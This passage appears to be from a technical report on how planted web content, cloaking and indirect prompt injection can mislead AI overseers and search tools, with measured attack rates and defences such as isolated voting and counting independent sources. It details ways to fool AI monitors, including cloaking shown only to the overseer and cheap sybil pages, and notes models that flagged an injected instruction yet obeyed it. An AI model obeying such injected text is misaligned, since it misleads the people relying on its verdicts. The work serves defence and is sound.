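The last two columns exclude tools that never cited the articles and, for the other tools, the days before their first citation. Across all tools and all seven days, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

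All four English-web tools (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) cited the articles on the invented concept. Only Perplexity cited those on the existing question, and none cited those on the product, so Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that the tools mostly did not cite the other topics. But the result for the invented concept was not a fluke. Liu and colleagues also published posts on ten more invented topics, and nine of those topics produced at least one citation or planted detail. Across all ten, 32.4% of answers cited a planted post.

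The amount of competing material probably explains much of the difference. Nobody else had written about the invented concept, whereas many pages already covered the existing question. The product was also new, but the questions about it were requests for comparisons and buying advice, which bring up pages about real products. Liu and colleagues caution that they can't isolate a cause because the topics, the competition and the kind of question all varied together.

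The Cornell Tech attack worked on subjects with plenty of competing material, but it had the advantage that the planted text was on a page the agents were already retrieving and that most of the questions asked for recommendations. A list of good restaurants can include one more name without contradicting any other source. An overseer's verdict on a factual claim may be harder to change, because other sources can contradict the planted one.

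A heavily covered subject can also contain a data void. In June 2026, Reddit users invented a story that J. D. Vance had bitten Donald Trump and infected him with rabies. Antipov (2026) reports in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* that fake posts, screenshots and a sham website helped the story mislead AI search tools. Tom's Guide covered one of these tools in *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Many pages discuss Trump, but presumably almost none had addressed whether he had rabies.

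The choice of host also mattered. Liu and colleagues wrote matched pairs of articles about five obscure places, and put one of each pair on a site that AI tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site showed up first in all five pairs. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any tool picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week.

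A respected host isn't always necessary, though. A BBC journalist wrote an article on his own little-visited site that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, although Claude was not. Hardly anyone would search for that topic, so the page had little or no competition. Search engines may also have been crawling his site regularly, which would explain why his page did better than the WordPress site.

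### When the host is honest and the passage is not

When a whole site gets a single trust score, a comment planted there gets the same score as everything else on the site. Under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's ranking method, the planted page scored 0.45 and ranked below an official guideline at 0.54. The same text on a site with a reliability of 0.9 would score 0.81 and rank above the guideline.

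Lowering the site's score would fix this example, but it would punish a victim of the spam. The shop owners in the deSEO attack were victims too, as were the members of r/biohackers, who can no longer start a thread about peptides even if they have nothing to sell. Manipulators could also exploit the penalties. For example, a company could plant obvious spam on a site that published an unfavourable review to get it penalised.

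Rented sections are different because the host agreed to them and usually profits. Penalising the host is fairer and may work better, since it can end the arrangement. The honest owner of an expired domain has gone, so the sensible response is to stop counting the reputation the domain earned before it changed hands.

Google's rules now also forbid attempts to manipulate AI answers, but comments on honest sites make the rule hard to apply. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites the Cornell Tech study as an example.

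### Discounting what users write

In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and MSN announced a way to deal with comment spam without penalizing blogs. They would support a link attribute called nofollow. If a blog's software added it to the links in comments, search engines would ignore those links when ranking pages. Nobody had to decide which comments were spam, because the software already recorded which parts of the page outsiders had written.

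Nofollow removed the ranking benefit of comment spam but didn't end it. Posting by program took almost no effort, so spammers had little reason to skip blogs that used nofollow, and some readers still clicked the links. The attribute also made search engines ignore good links. When English-language Wikipedia applied it to external links in 2007, links its editors had checked counted no more than a spammer's. In 2019, Google began treating nofollow as a hint it could disregard, partly because the ignored links contained useful information.

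An overseer would need a similar label for text, since a comment can mislead it even without a link. On a news site or blog, the page layout usually separates the article from the comments, so an operator could often add the label automatically. This wouldn't help on Reddit, where users write nearly everything.

The bluntest option is to block all user-written platforms. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them in Co-STORM, which cut the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2. The average grade that a language model gave the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, arguing that their measures aren't sensitive to the loss of first-hand experience. They may be right, but the drop in grades was small.

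That drawback could be greater for an overseer that checks narrow claims, since forum posts by a few owners may be the only independent evidence. An intermediate rule, like the one for the Estonian engineer's blog, would let the overseer treat such posts as a reason to doubt a claim but not as enough to settle it.

### Judging passages and authors separately

Google may treat a section that differs sharply from the rest of a site as a separate site, so that it doesn't benefit from the host's reputation. This works for coupons on a newspaper's site, and deSEO detected hacked shops by comparing their new pages with their old ones. Both methods rely on the material differing from the rest of the site, and a comment about restaurants planted in a thread about restaurants doesn't stand out that way.

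Zhang and colleagues tried three methods of detecting planted snippets by how predictable their wording was. The methods ranked a planted snippet as more fluent than an honest one 62 to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so a filter that rejects odd-looking text would tend to discard the honest snippets. Checking the finished reports didn't help either. The attack changed so little that an attacked report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to one another. The researchers also considered having a language model screen every user-written snippet. They estimated that this would add 7 to 11% to the number of model calls, but did not estimate how many planted snippets it would catch.

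Judging authors may be more promising, because an account has a history even if a comment looks ordinary. But account age is a weak signal. When Liu and colleagues paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented research topic, it published 13 posts on five sites in under half an hour, and the AI tool Doubao cited one within the next hour. The posts came from established accounts that had previously posted about unrelated lines of business. An abrupt change of subject or near-identical posts on several sites at about the same time might have exposed these accounts. Liu and colleagues suggest both as warning signs but haven't measured how often honest accounts would show them.

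Hosts can remove planted posts, but an overseer may keep retrieving them for some time afterward. Liu and colleagues deleted the articles from their first experiment after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing some of them four days later. An overseer could check that a page still exists before relying on a stored copy, although honest pages disappear too.

### Limiting reliance on any one host

An operator could also cap how many passages come from a single host. Suppose the judge reads eight passages and no host may supply more than two. One forum could no longer fill the list, but the marketing company's 13 posts still could, with two posts from each of three sites and one from each of the other two. The cap wouldn't have stopped the Cornell Tech attack, because it needed only one page. Liu and colleagues suggest limits of this kind but didn't test any. They warn that such limits could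 hurt narrow queries for which a specialised site is legitimately the main source.

Operators can start by finding out which sites their overseer depends on and how easily a stranger can post there. In the Fudan study, an average of 8.2 of each tool's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. Reddit was one of the harder sites for a new account to post on, because of its entry requirements and strict moderation. The tools also differed in which sites they relied on and how heavily, so an audit of one overseer may reveal little about another. The share of citations that came from a tool's 20 most-cited sites ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Baidu's Wenxin.

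## Pages that show machines and people different content

The moderators of r/biohackers could act against planted posts because they could read them. A site's operator can avoid such scrutiny by giving machines content that people never see. Search spammers gave search engines a page full of keywords so that it would rank, and showed visitors a shop. Someone trying to mislead an overseer could use the same methods to hide false evidence from human reviewers.

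### Hidden text, redirection and cloaking

Spammers can hide text from people by making it white on a white background, but a crawler that reads the page's source code without rendering the page treats it as ordinary text. They can also use a script to redirect people's browsers to another page. A crawler that doesn't run scripts indexes the first page instead.

A server that uses cloaking chooses which page to send when it receives a request, so cloaking works however much of the page the crawler reads. The server has to recognise the crawler from the request. A request normally includes a User-Agent, a line of text naming the software that sent it, such as "Googlebot". It also comes from an IP address, which the server can check against the addresses search companies use.

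A search company can easily change the name its crawler gives, but it needs new addresses to get past the address check, and spammers can discover those too. Wang (2014), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Undermining Search Result Poisoning*, points out that removing a cloaked page from the results can reveal which address the search company used to inspect it.

### Comparing copies of a page

The obvious defence is to download a page once as a crawler and once as a browser and compare the copies, but legitimate pages often differ too. Headlines change, and a college's home page may feature a different professor on each visit. Some sites leave advertising links out of the copy they send to crawlers, which helps search engines that rank pages by links.

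*Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (Wu and Davison, 2006) uses the term "semantic cloaking" for differences between the crawler and browser copies of a page that are likely to deceive a ranking algorithm. To separate these from ordinary changes, Wu and Davison needed at least two crawler copies and two browser copies, downloaded alternately. A rotating headline differs between the two browser copies as well as between browser and crawler copies. A list of camera brands that appears in both crawler copies but neither browser copy is more suspicious.

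Downloading four copies of all 4,378,870 pages from the Open Directory would have taken about 17.5 million downloads, so the researchers split the work into two stages. They first compared one browser copy and one crawler copy of each page, and kept the page only if the crawler's copy contained more than three words missing from the browser's. This left 364,993 pages. They then downloaded two more copies of each remaining page and gave a classifier 162 features of the four copies. The two stages took about 9.5 million downloads in total.

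The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 1,285 hand-labelled pages from the results of popular searches. Over five random splits, its precision averaged 93% and its recall 85%. On 400 of the Open Directory candidates, precision was 91.5% and recall 82.7%. A version that used only the first two copies had higher recall (90%) but lower precision (77%), so almost a quarter of the pages it flagged were false positives.

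These recall figures leave out some cloaking. The Open Directory sample contained only pages that had passed the first stage. All the requests also came from a university, so the test missed sites that recognised crawlers by IP address.

Wu and Davison's method also relied on spammers adding many keywords. Someone misleading an overseer might need to change only one number. If the maker of the Norvik 3 showed people "−15 °C" and the overseer "−30 °C", the method's first stage, which ignores terms containing digits, would discard the page as harmless.

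### Visitors from search and overlaid shops

Spammers who hacked other people's sites had to hide from the owners as well as from search engines. Many showed their scam only to people who had clicked on a search result, so an owner who typed in the address saw the site unchanged. A server can detect these clicks because browsers usually report the page a visitor came from.

To detect this, a search company also has to imitate someone arriving from search. Wang built a system called Dagger that fetched each result as a searcher clicking on it, as Googlebot, and as a person arriving directly. It first discarded the almost 90% of pages whose copies nearly matched. It then compared the searcher's copy with the search engine's snippet, and compared the layouts of the remaining copies, since a blog's text changes far more often than its layout.

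Over five months in 2011, Dagger classed an average of 9.4% of Google's top 100 results for pharmaceutical searches as cloaked. Of 317 flagged Google results checked by hand, 29 had harmless content.

Dagger didn't run scripts at first because that would have slowed it down. In a later study of counterfeit luxury goods, Wang found shops that exploited this kind of shortcut. The server often sent everyone the same page, and a script then opened the shop in a frame covering the whole window. A crawler that read only the source code got the original page without the shop.

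To find the overlay, the detector had to run the scripts and measure the frame as a browser would display it. A frame alone was weak evidence, because many honest sites use them for advertising. Rendering took so much computing power that the detector checked at most three pages per site at a time and skipped sites it had previously found clean. It could therefore miss a shop added to one of those sites later.

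### Why overseers are harder to protect

Search spammers had to show people the scam to make money, so defenders could compare what people saw with what a crawler received. Wang had Google Translate fetch 20,000 cloaked pages, so that the requests came from Google's own addresses. More than half of the pages checked whether a request came from Google's addresses, but Dagger had still detected them because whatever they sent to a fake Googlebot differed from the scam they showed to people.

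A site that targets an AI overseer can show an honest page to everyone else, including anyone who imitates the overseer from another address. A reviewer who opens the cited link sees the honest page and has no reason to suspect the overseer's verdict. An outside auditor can't detect the difference either, but the overseer's operator can, by comparing the copy the overseer received with one fetched by an ordinary browser from an unlisted address.

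In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) tested whether 4,705 popular sites showed AI agents different content than they showed browsers in October 2026. They fetched each page under the names of several AI agents, and three times as an otherwise identical browser to measure how much the page changed on its own. When they used the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher, 74% of sites returned the same content as they did to the browser, 5% returned altered content and 21% refused the request.

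Most of the alterations weren't specific to AI, since a bot with an invented name got altered content on 2.9% of sites. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive. One of them, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored copy in the page it gave AI agents but not in the page it gave people and Googlebot.

The researchers could use an agent's name but not its IP address, so they would have missed cloaking aimed only at the real agent. The same limitation inflated their count of refusals. Anthropic's real fetcher received 77% of a sample of pages that sites had refused to serve to the researchers' imitation of it. Refusals still matter to an overseer, because a site that blocks it may have the only genuine evidence on a claim.

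### Instructions addressed to the model

A page can also contain instructions meant for the model, a technique called indirect prompt injection. For example, a page might include an instruction for an overseer to trust that page above every other source. This can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the retrieved page as one body of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

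Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for known phrasings of instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 12,075 embedded instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They then added results from two other search services. In the combined set, 87% of the instructions were invisible to people. Most were meant to disrupt AI systems or protect content from them, and about a tenth tried to promote something or improve its reputation. The search would have missed unfamiliar wording, most other languages and cloaked pages.

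Google also scanned the public web and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to deter AI readers, with little sophistication. But the number it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions. The results depended on how the models received the page:

| Form of the page | Model followed the instruction | Error |
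| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so a hidden instruction looks like ordinary content. The low rates for the last two forms are partly misleading, because many models failed on the long inputs before they could follow any instruction. In six cases, a model pointed out the embedded instruction and followed it anyway.

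Those instructions were mostly crude, and skilled attackers do better against some systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, and newer models weren't consistently safer.

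The best recent results are much stronger. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that extra safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that its successor, Claude Opus 5, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test, attackers given 15 attempts still succeeded 2% of the time.

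These tests mainly concern agents that carry out tasks, and an overseer may be easier to influence because the attacker only has to change a verdict. Some sites make milder requests by publishing files on how AI systems should describe them or which of their products to recommend. Chen and colleagues found that including such a request made six open models about seven percentage points more likely to give the requested answer. Warning the models that retrieved text was untrusted hardly reduced this difference. A model that ignored every embedded instruction could still be misled by a false statement hidden in the same place.

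### Defences and what they miss

Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search tools also fetch pages while identifying as a browser, and flag text found only in the AI's copy. This is practical for an overseer that reads only a few passages per claim. But the comparison can't detect false evidence that a site shows to everyone, and it may miss small changes. If a site altered one figure on a 1,000-word page, the two copies would differ by about 1% on the researchers' main measure, well below their 5% threshold. Their check for added text would probably miss the change too, because it ignores sentences that mostly match. Comparing only the passages that the overseer's verdict relies on would be more sensitive.

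An overseer that reads only what a browser displays would avoid most of the hidden instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, and it would see shops overlaid on other pages. But rendering a page takes longer than reading its source code, and it can leave out honest text, such as image descriptions for blind readers. It also doesn't stop cloaking, because the browser displays whichever page the server sends.

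The operator can store the exact text that the judge received so that a reviewer can see it later. A screenshot isn't enough because it leaves out hidden text, and a link isn't enough because the page may soon change. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages about three months after the October crawl, 34% of the instructions embedded in HTML elements were gone. A stored copy can't prevent a wrong verdict, and it helps only if somebody reads it. It can't reveal cloaking by itself, so the operator should also store the copy that a browser receives at the same moment.

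An operator can accept only evidence that predates the claim being checked, as in AVeriTeC, which keeps out pages planted in response to the claim. The date on a page is weak evidence of its age because the page's owner can change it, so the operator needs a dated copy from an independent archive. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 89% of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues looked up. However, a site can also show an archive's crawler different content from what it shows people.

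Age doesn't make a page trustworthy either, since about 66% of those year-old copies already contained embedded instructions. A date limit can also favour whoever publishes first. If the maker of the Norvik 3 pump published false test results before the launch, an overseer limited to pre-launch evidence would admit those results and exclude every independent test carried out after the pump went on sale.

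## How planted evidence changes a verdict, and what voting among sources prevents

A false page that looks the same to every visitor passes the checks for cloaking and hidden instructions. It can still change an overseer's verdict if the retriever returns it and the judge gives it more weight than the honest evidence and its own knowledge. Giving each retrieved passage one vote limits the influence of any single page, but a manipulator can publish many pages for little money.

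### Why headline success rates run high

As with the planted Reddit snippets, a planted page's chance of success on a claim is the chance that the retriever returns it multiplied by the chance that it then changes the verdict. Many published success rates measure only the second factor. One of the highest, up to 90.5%, comes from SafeSearch, a test described in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) that added one unreliable website to real search results in 300 test cases. If a search engine returned such a page for only one claim in 20, the overall rate would be at most about 4.5%. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) studies agents that search the open web, but it also assumes that the search engine returns a planted page for every query the manipulator targets.

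Multiplying the average chance that a planted page is retrieved by the average chance that it then changes the verdict can underestimate how often the attack succeeds. Suppose half of an overseer's claims fall in data voids, where the retriever returns a planted page 90% of the time and the page changes the verdict in 90% of those cases. For the other half, both figures are 10%. The page then succeeds on 81% of the first half and 1% of the second, or 41% overall. A test that forced the page into every set of results would show a 50% success rate. Multiplying that by the average retrieval rate, also 50%, gives only 25%. The estimate is too low because a shortage of honest evidence makes a planted page both easier to retrieve and more persuasive.

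The second factor also depends on what the judge learned in training. According to research summarised in *With Argus Eyes* (2026), language models often accept coherent evidence that contradicts their training, but tend to favour their training when the evidence is mixed. One accurate passage might therefore be enough to protect a well-known fact.

### How often planted answers win

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin et al., 2025) compared seven attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer and three meant to make the model refuse to answer. In the main tests, GPT-4o-mini answered each question from the top five retrieved texts. In the standard version of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, most questions had only one correct text among those five. The researchers built two larger versions by adding more texts with the correct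 answer.

| Result on Natural Questions | Standard | More correct texts | Many more correct texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval of planted texts (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.78–0.96 | 0.07–0.53 | 0–0.24 |
| Planted answer given | 51–97% | 4–50% | 0–20% |
| Correct answer given | 1–33% | 36–87% | 74–97% |
| Refusals, under the attacks that aim for one | 59–87% | 1–5% | 1–4% |

The first three rows cover the seven attacks that aim for a wrong answer. The first row suggests that the added texts worked largely by pushing the planted ones out of the top five. They also helped after retrieval. When the model read more than five texts from the larger versions, it saw more planted texts but also more correct ones, so most attacks became no more effective. In the standard version, reading up to 30 texts gave little protection because the extra ones were mostly irrelevant. An overseer checking a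 narrow claim probably can't protect itself just by reading further down the list.

All ten models tested were vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant to wrong answers, still gave the planted answer to between 42% and 85% of the questions in the standard version. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

Success rates were much lower in the larger test in Lee and Kim's *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026). They used 21 million Wikipedia passages and planted six passages for each of 2,982 questions. Five models, answering from the top ten passages, gave the planted answer 15 to 22% of the time, compared with about 1% when nothing was planted. The share of correct answers fell by 8.5 to 15.5 percentage points. Even these figures don't fully include the first factor, because Lee and Kim put the planted passages straight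 into the shortlist, where they had to survive re-ranking but didn't have to be found among the 21 million.

In a second condition, Lee and Kim fixed the top ten passages at six planted ones, two that supported the correct answer and two fillers. The models gave the planted answer 16 to 22% of the time, hardly more than before, but gave the correct answer only 12 to 19% of the time. Otherwise they declined to answer or gave a third answer. Two models each gave the planted answer about 21% of the time, but one declined to answer 36% of the time and the other 20%. A success rate that counts only planted answers misses most of this damage, because an attacker who only wants to stop an overseer from reaching the right verdict can succeed without getting it to give the planted answer.

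Fact-checkers are vulnerable too. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) report in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* that false evidence making up 3.1 to 7.4% of a training collection cut the F1 score by up to 46.9%, even though the evidence retrieved in the final test was clean. Wei and colleagues find that such weaknesses have still been studied less than the use of language models to create or detect misinformation.

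### Which tests resemble a live web index

A live index covers popular subjects thousands of times over and obscure ones barely at all, and its ranking has to resist spam. No test described here reproduces all these conditions. Lee and Kim's collection is large, but it is an encyclopedia with no spam of its own. SafeSearch uses real search results but doesn't require the attacker to get a page into them. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which proposes a defence, searches collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts but fixes the planted share at 20% of the retrieved results. With eight results, that rounds down to one planted passage, however large the collection. The size of the corpus is therefore little guide to how hard the attack would be in practice.

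Zhang, Xin and colleagues' versions may be the most useful guide, because an overseer faces claims at both extremes. A claim about the capital of France resembles the version with many correct texts. The claim that the Norvik 3 works at −30 °C resembles the standard version or is a harder case, since there may be no correct text.

The Fudan experiment measured the whole chain on the live web, but it mostly used invented topics that no honest page discussed, and it used hosts that AI tools often cited. Agents that run several searches have some further protection. *Security of Deep Research Agents* cites a study in which follow-up searches often diluted the effect of a single planted page. Attacks succeeded significantly more often when planted material appeared in every search's results.

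### Reading each passage alone

When a judge reads all its passages together, one of them can change how it interprets the rest, for instance through an embedded instruction. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this with a method called RobustRAG, which isolates the passages and then combines the answers. For an overseer with a fixed set of verdicts, it would work like this:

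1. The retriever returns k passages.
2. The judge reads the claim with the first passage only, and returns "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". It then does the same for each of the others, without seeing its earlier answers.
3. The overseer discards the "not enough information" answers, which count as abstentions.
4. The verdict with the most remaining votes wins.

A planted passage can control only its own vote. It also takes up a place in the top k, so it may push out one genuine passage.

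Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It then asks the model to answer the question from the most frequent keywords, without showing it the passages again. Repeating a word a hundred times in one passage therefore adds at most one to its count.

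### What a certificate promises

Suppose ten passages have one vote each, and every honest passage gives the correct verdict. Four planted passages lose by 6 votes to 4, five produce a tie, and six win. But if only two of the honest passages address the claim and the rest abstain, three planted passages win by 3 votes to 2. Two can win if they push out both relevant passages, which could happen if those were ranked ninth and tenth.

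Xiang and colleagues use this arithmetic to prove a guarantee. Let k′ be the largest number of planted passages the defence has to withstand. They remove the k′ lowest-ranked passages from a clean set of results, since planted passages could push those out, and count the votes of the rest. If the leading answer is ahead by more than k′ votes, k′ planted passages cannot change the outcome, whatever they contain and however much the attacker knows about the defence. If that answer is also correct, the question counts towards the certified accuracy.

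They took the top ten Google results for each question and allowed for one planted passage:

| Type of question | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice, recent news | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answer, recent news | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answer, Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

An overseer's task is closest to multiple choice, where the guarantee is strongest. On short answers about recent news, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted. These certified figures are minimums, and accuracy under actual attacks was usually higher. When there was no attack, the defence reduced accuracy only slightly, by at most seven percentage points on question answering. It took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

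The guarantee covers only what happens after retrieval, and it assumes that at most k′ of the retrieved passages are planted, which the operator can't verify. Calculating it requires clean passages and the correct answer, so it measures past performance on questions with known answers, and an operator can't use it to certify a new claim.

Isolation also stops the judge from combining passages. Verifying the claim about Acme's founder takes three passages, and the judge would abstain on each if it read them separately. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, ran a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several passages. With a strict voting rule, it gave the planted answer 1% of the time but the correct answer only 5% of the time.

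Their own defence, TRIS, filters the passages and then lets the model read the survivors together. With GPT-3.5-turbo and 100 questions from each of three sets, it cut the rate of planted answers from 64–87% to 3–14%. Compared with no attack, accuracy was 2 points lower on Natural Questions, 6 on MS MARCO and 16 on HotpotQA. These tests used a small subset of Wikipedia, and filters can do much worse on text they weren't designed for. Qazi and colleagues found that one earlier filter, reported to detect 94% of planted passages, caught only 27–38% of their fluent false evidence. Their own filter caught 70–86%.

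*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses isolation only to choose which documents to trust. The model answers from each document alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. The model then reads the whole group together. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents on Natural Questions, accuracy without an attack was 66.0% with the defence and 66.6% without it. When the top document contained a planted instruction, the figures were 59.6% and 31.2%. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false facts.

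The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are planted and that the contradiction checker rarely makes a mistake. The method favors higher-ranked documents because search companies have spent decades making the top positions hard to capture. This is reasonable for a popular product search, but in a data void even a weak page can rank first. The method also discards documents that don't address the question before it looks for the largest group, so three planted documents would again outnumber two honest ones.

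### Counting sources instead of passages

All these guarantees depend on the number of documents, and documents cost very little. At the price the marketing company charged in the Fudan study, the six posts needed to outvote four honest passages would cost about $6.50, if the retriever returned them all. Votes would be harder to buy if the overseer counted one per independent source, but the overseer would have to know which documents come from the same source.

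Removing near-duplicates is the simplest approach. It worked perfectly on copies in Lee and Kim's tests, but rewording defeated the version that compares words:

| Filter | Groups of copies flagged | Groups of reworded passages flagged | Honest pairs on the same topic flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
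| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle embedding setting looks usable if the overseer merges votes instead of deleting passages. Eight honest passages on one topic form 28 pairs, so the filter would wrongly merge about one pair for every two claims. At the 0.90 setting, it would wrongly merge three or four pairs per claim. But Lee and Kim's planted passages were written to avoid shared words, not similar embeddings, so a manipulator who knew about the filter might evade it more often.

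Rewording also made the passages more persuasive. When Lee and Kim forced six planted passages into the top ten, one model gave the planted answer to 22.8% of questions if the passages were reworded and 4.0% if they were near-identical. The near-identical passages still did harm, because the model answered only 16.4% of questions correctly when given them.

Another approach is to trace each claim to its origin. Ten news sites that rewrite one press release provide one piece of evidence, even if they are honest and have different owners. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had all passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that traced back to too few independent origins. In a further 12.5%, it ignored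 a conflict between sources.

Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to judge how well an answer uses its sources. It assigned the right one of seven grades 83.9% of the time, up from 38.3% before training. Tracing where information originated is only one of the decisions behind a grade, so these figures don't show how well the model does it. The model also judges from the retrieved documents, which may not include where their information came from, and a manipulator has good reason to leave that out.

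Counting origins helps when they are known. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), adding more reports from the same origins made a simple method of combining reports increasingly overconfident, without a comparable gain in accuracy. A method that accounted for shared origins stayed well calibrated, meaning its confidence matched how often it was right. The test used one small model and synthetic documents.

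Tracing origins isn't enough if one party can write several original documents, each with its own invented test results. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, therefore count the parties a manipulator would have to control. For each source i, let D_i be the set of parties who could each corrupt it single-handedly. The number of independent sources is then the size of the smallest set X that includes at least one party from every D_i:

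$$m = \min\{|X| : X \cap D_i \neq \emptyset \text{ for all } i\}$$

Suppose five pages state that the Norvik 3 works at −30 °C. Three belong to the same publisher. The other two have different owners, but both repeat the manufacturer's press release. An attacker could corrupt all five pages by controlling only the publisher and the manufacturer, so m is 2.

Independent sources are scarce even in official records. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists, counting lists from the same jurisdiction or body as one source. About three-quarters had a single source, and only about 15% had three or more. None of 450 sampled software packages had three independent sources for where its code came from. The build record and the link back to the code were not independent of each other, because both were produced on GitHub and one break-in could forge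 both.

These records at least have known issuers. Pandey and colleagues' guarantee requires that nobody can forge a record's link to its issuer, and the open web has no comparable protection. A manipulator can register six sites under six names. Shared machines or near-identical page designs might reveal that one operator runs them all, but a careful operator can avoid both.

In a closed library, the operator can instead control which documents are admitted. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested several defences for a library of building rules, and the most effective excluded any document that wasn't on a register, regardless of its content. Some planted text still got through in summaries the system had written while indexing. A register also can't distinguish a false new document from a genuine amendment,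 and users of such a library often need new amendments most.

### When many pages share a few origins

Sources can lose their independence without anyone trying to mislead the overseer. Yu and colleagues simulated this for 1,000 questions. They collected ten web pages per question through Google, then added 20 generated articles one at a time. Each article combined material from a random selection of the original pages, as a content farm might.

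By the end, the generated articles made up about 80% of the top ten results and 82 to 87% of the citations in the answers. Accuracy barely changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with a ranker that matched words and from 68.4% to 70.2% with one based on a language model. The generated articles were correct more often than the original pages (67% compared with 52%), which probably helped. An operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that the sources had changed.

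Yu and colleagues call this retrieval collapse and describe it as a severe loss of source diversity. They measured the share of generated pages and didn't count independent origins, but eight of the top ten passages were rewritten from the same ten pages that supplied the other two. If one original contained an error, several articles could repeat it in different words, and an overseer that counted passages would give each of them a vote.

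The researchers also tried articles with deliberate errors. With the word-matching ranker, these articles filled 19 to 24% of the top ten once they made up at least half of the available pages, and accuracy fell to 65.6%. The language-model ranker kept nearly all of them out. The simulation used at most 30 pages per question, so it shows how such a shift could happen but not how far it has gone on the real web.

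### Abstaining when independent evidence is thin

An overseer can require a minimum number of independent sources and return "not enough information" when it finds fewer. Pandey and colleagues distinguish two levels of protection. At the stricter level, the system still reaches the right answer after a manipulator corrupts some sources. At the weaker level, it may abstain but never gives a wrong answer. The weaker level needs fewer sources. If two independent sources agree and at most one is corrupt, their shared answer must be right, because at least one of them is uncorrupted. The overseer needs three sources to reach the right answer despite one corrupt source.

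The choice of voting rule determines what a manipulator has to do. The table assumes that every honest source answers correctly and that the overseer abstains if no verdict meets the rule:

| Independent sources | To force a wrong verdict, if all must agree | To block a verdict, if all must agree | To force a wrong verdict by majority | To block a majority verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
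| 2 | Corrupt 2 | Corrupt 1 | Corrupt 2 | Corrupt 1 |
| 3 | Corrupt 3 | Corrupt 1 | Corrupt 2 | Corrupt 2 |
| 5 | Corrupt 5 | Corrupt 1 | Corrupt 3 | Corrupt 3 |

Even when nobody is manipulating the evidence, a rule that required two independent sources would leave about three-quarters of such claims without a verdict, if the sanctions records are any guide. Lee and Kim's results still suggest that a fixed minimum number of sources, set outside the model, works better than letting the judge decide when the evidence is too thin. When planted passages competed for places in the normal way, all five models abstained less often than before, by 2 to 11.5 percentage points. The passages supplied answers in cases where the models would otherwise have abstained.

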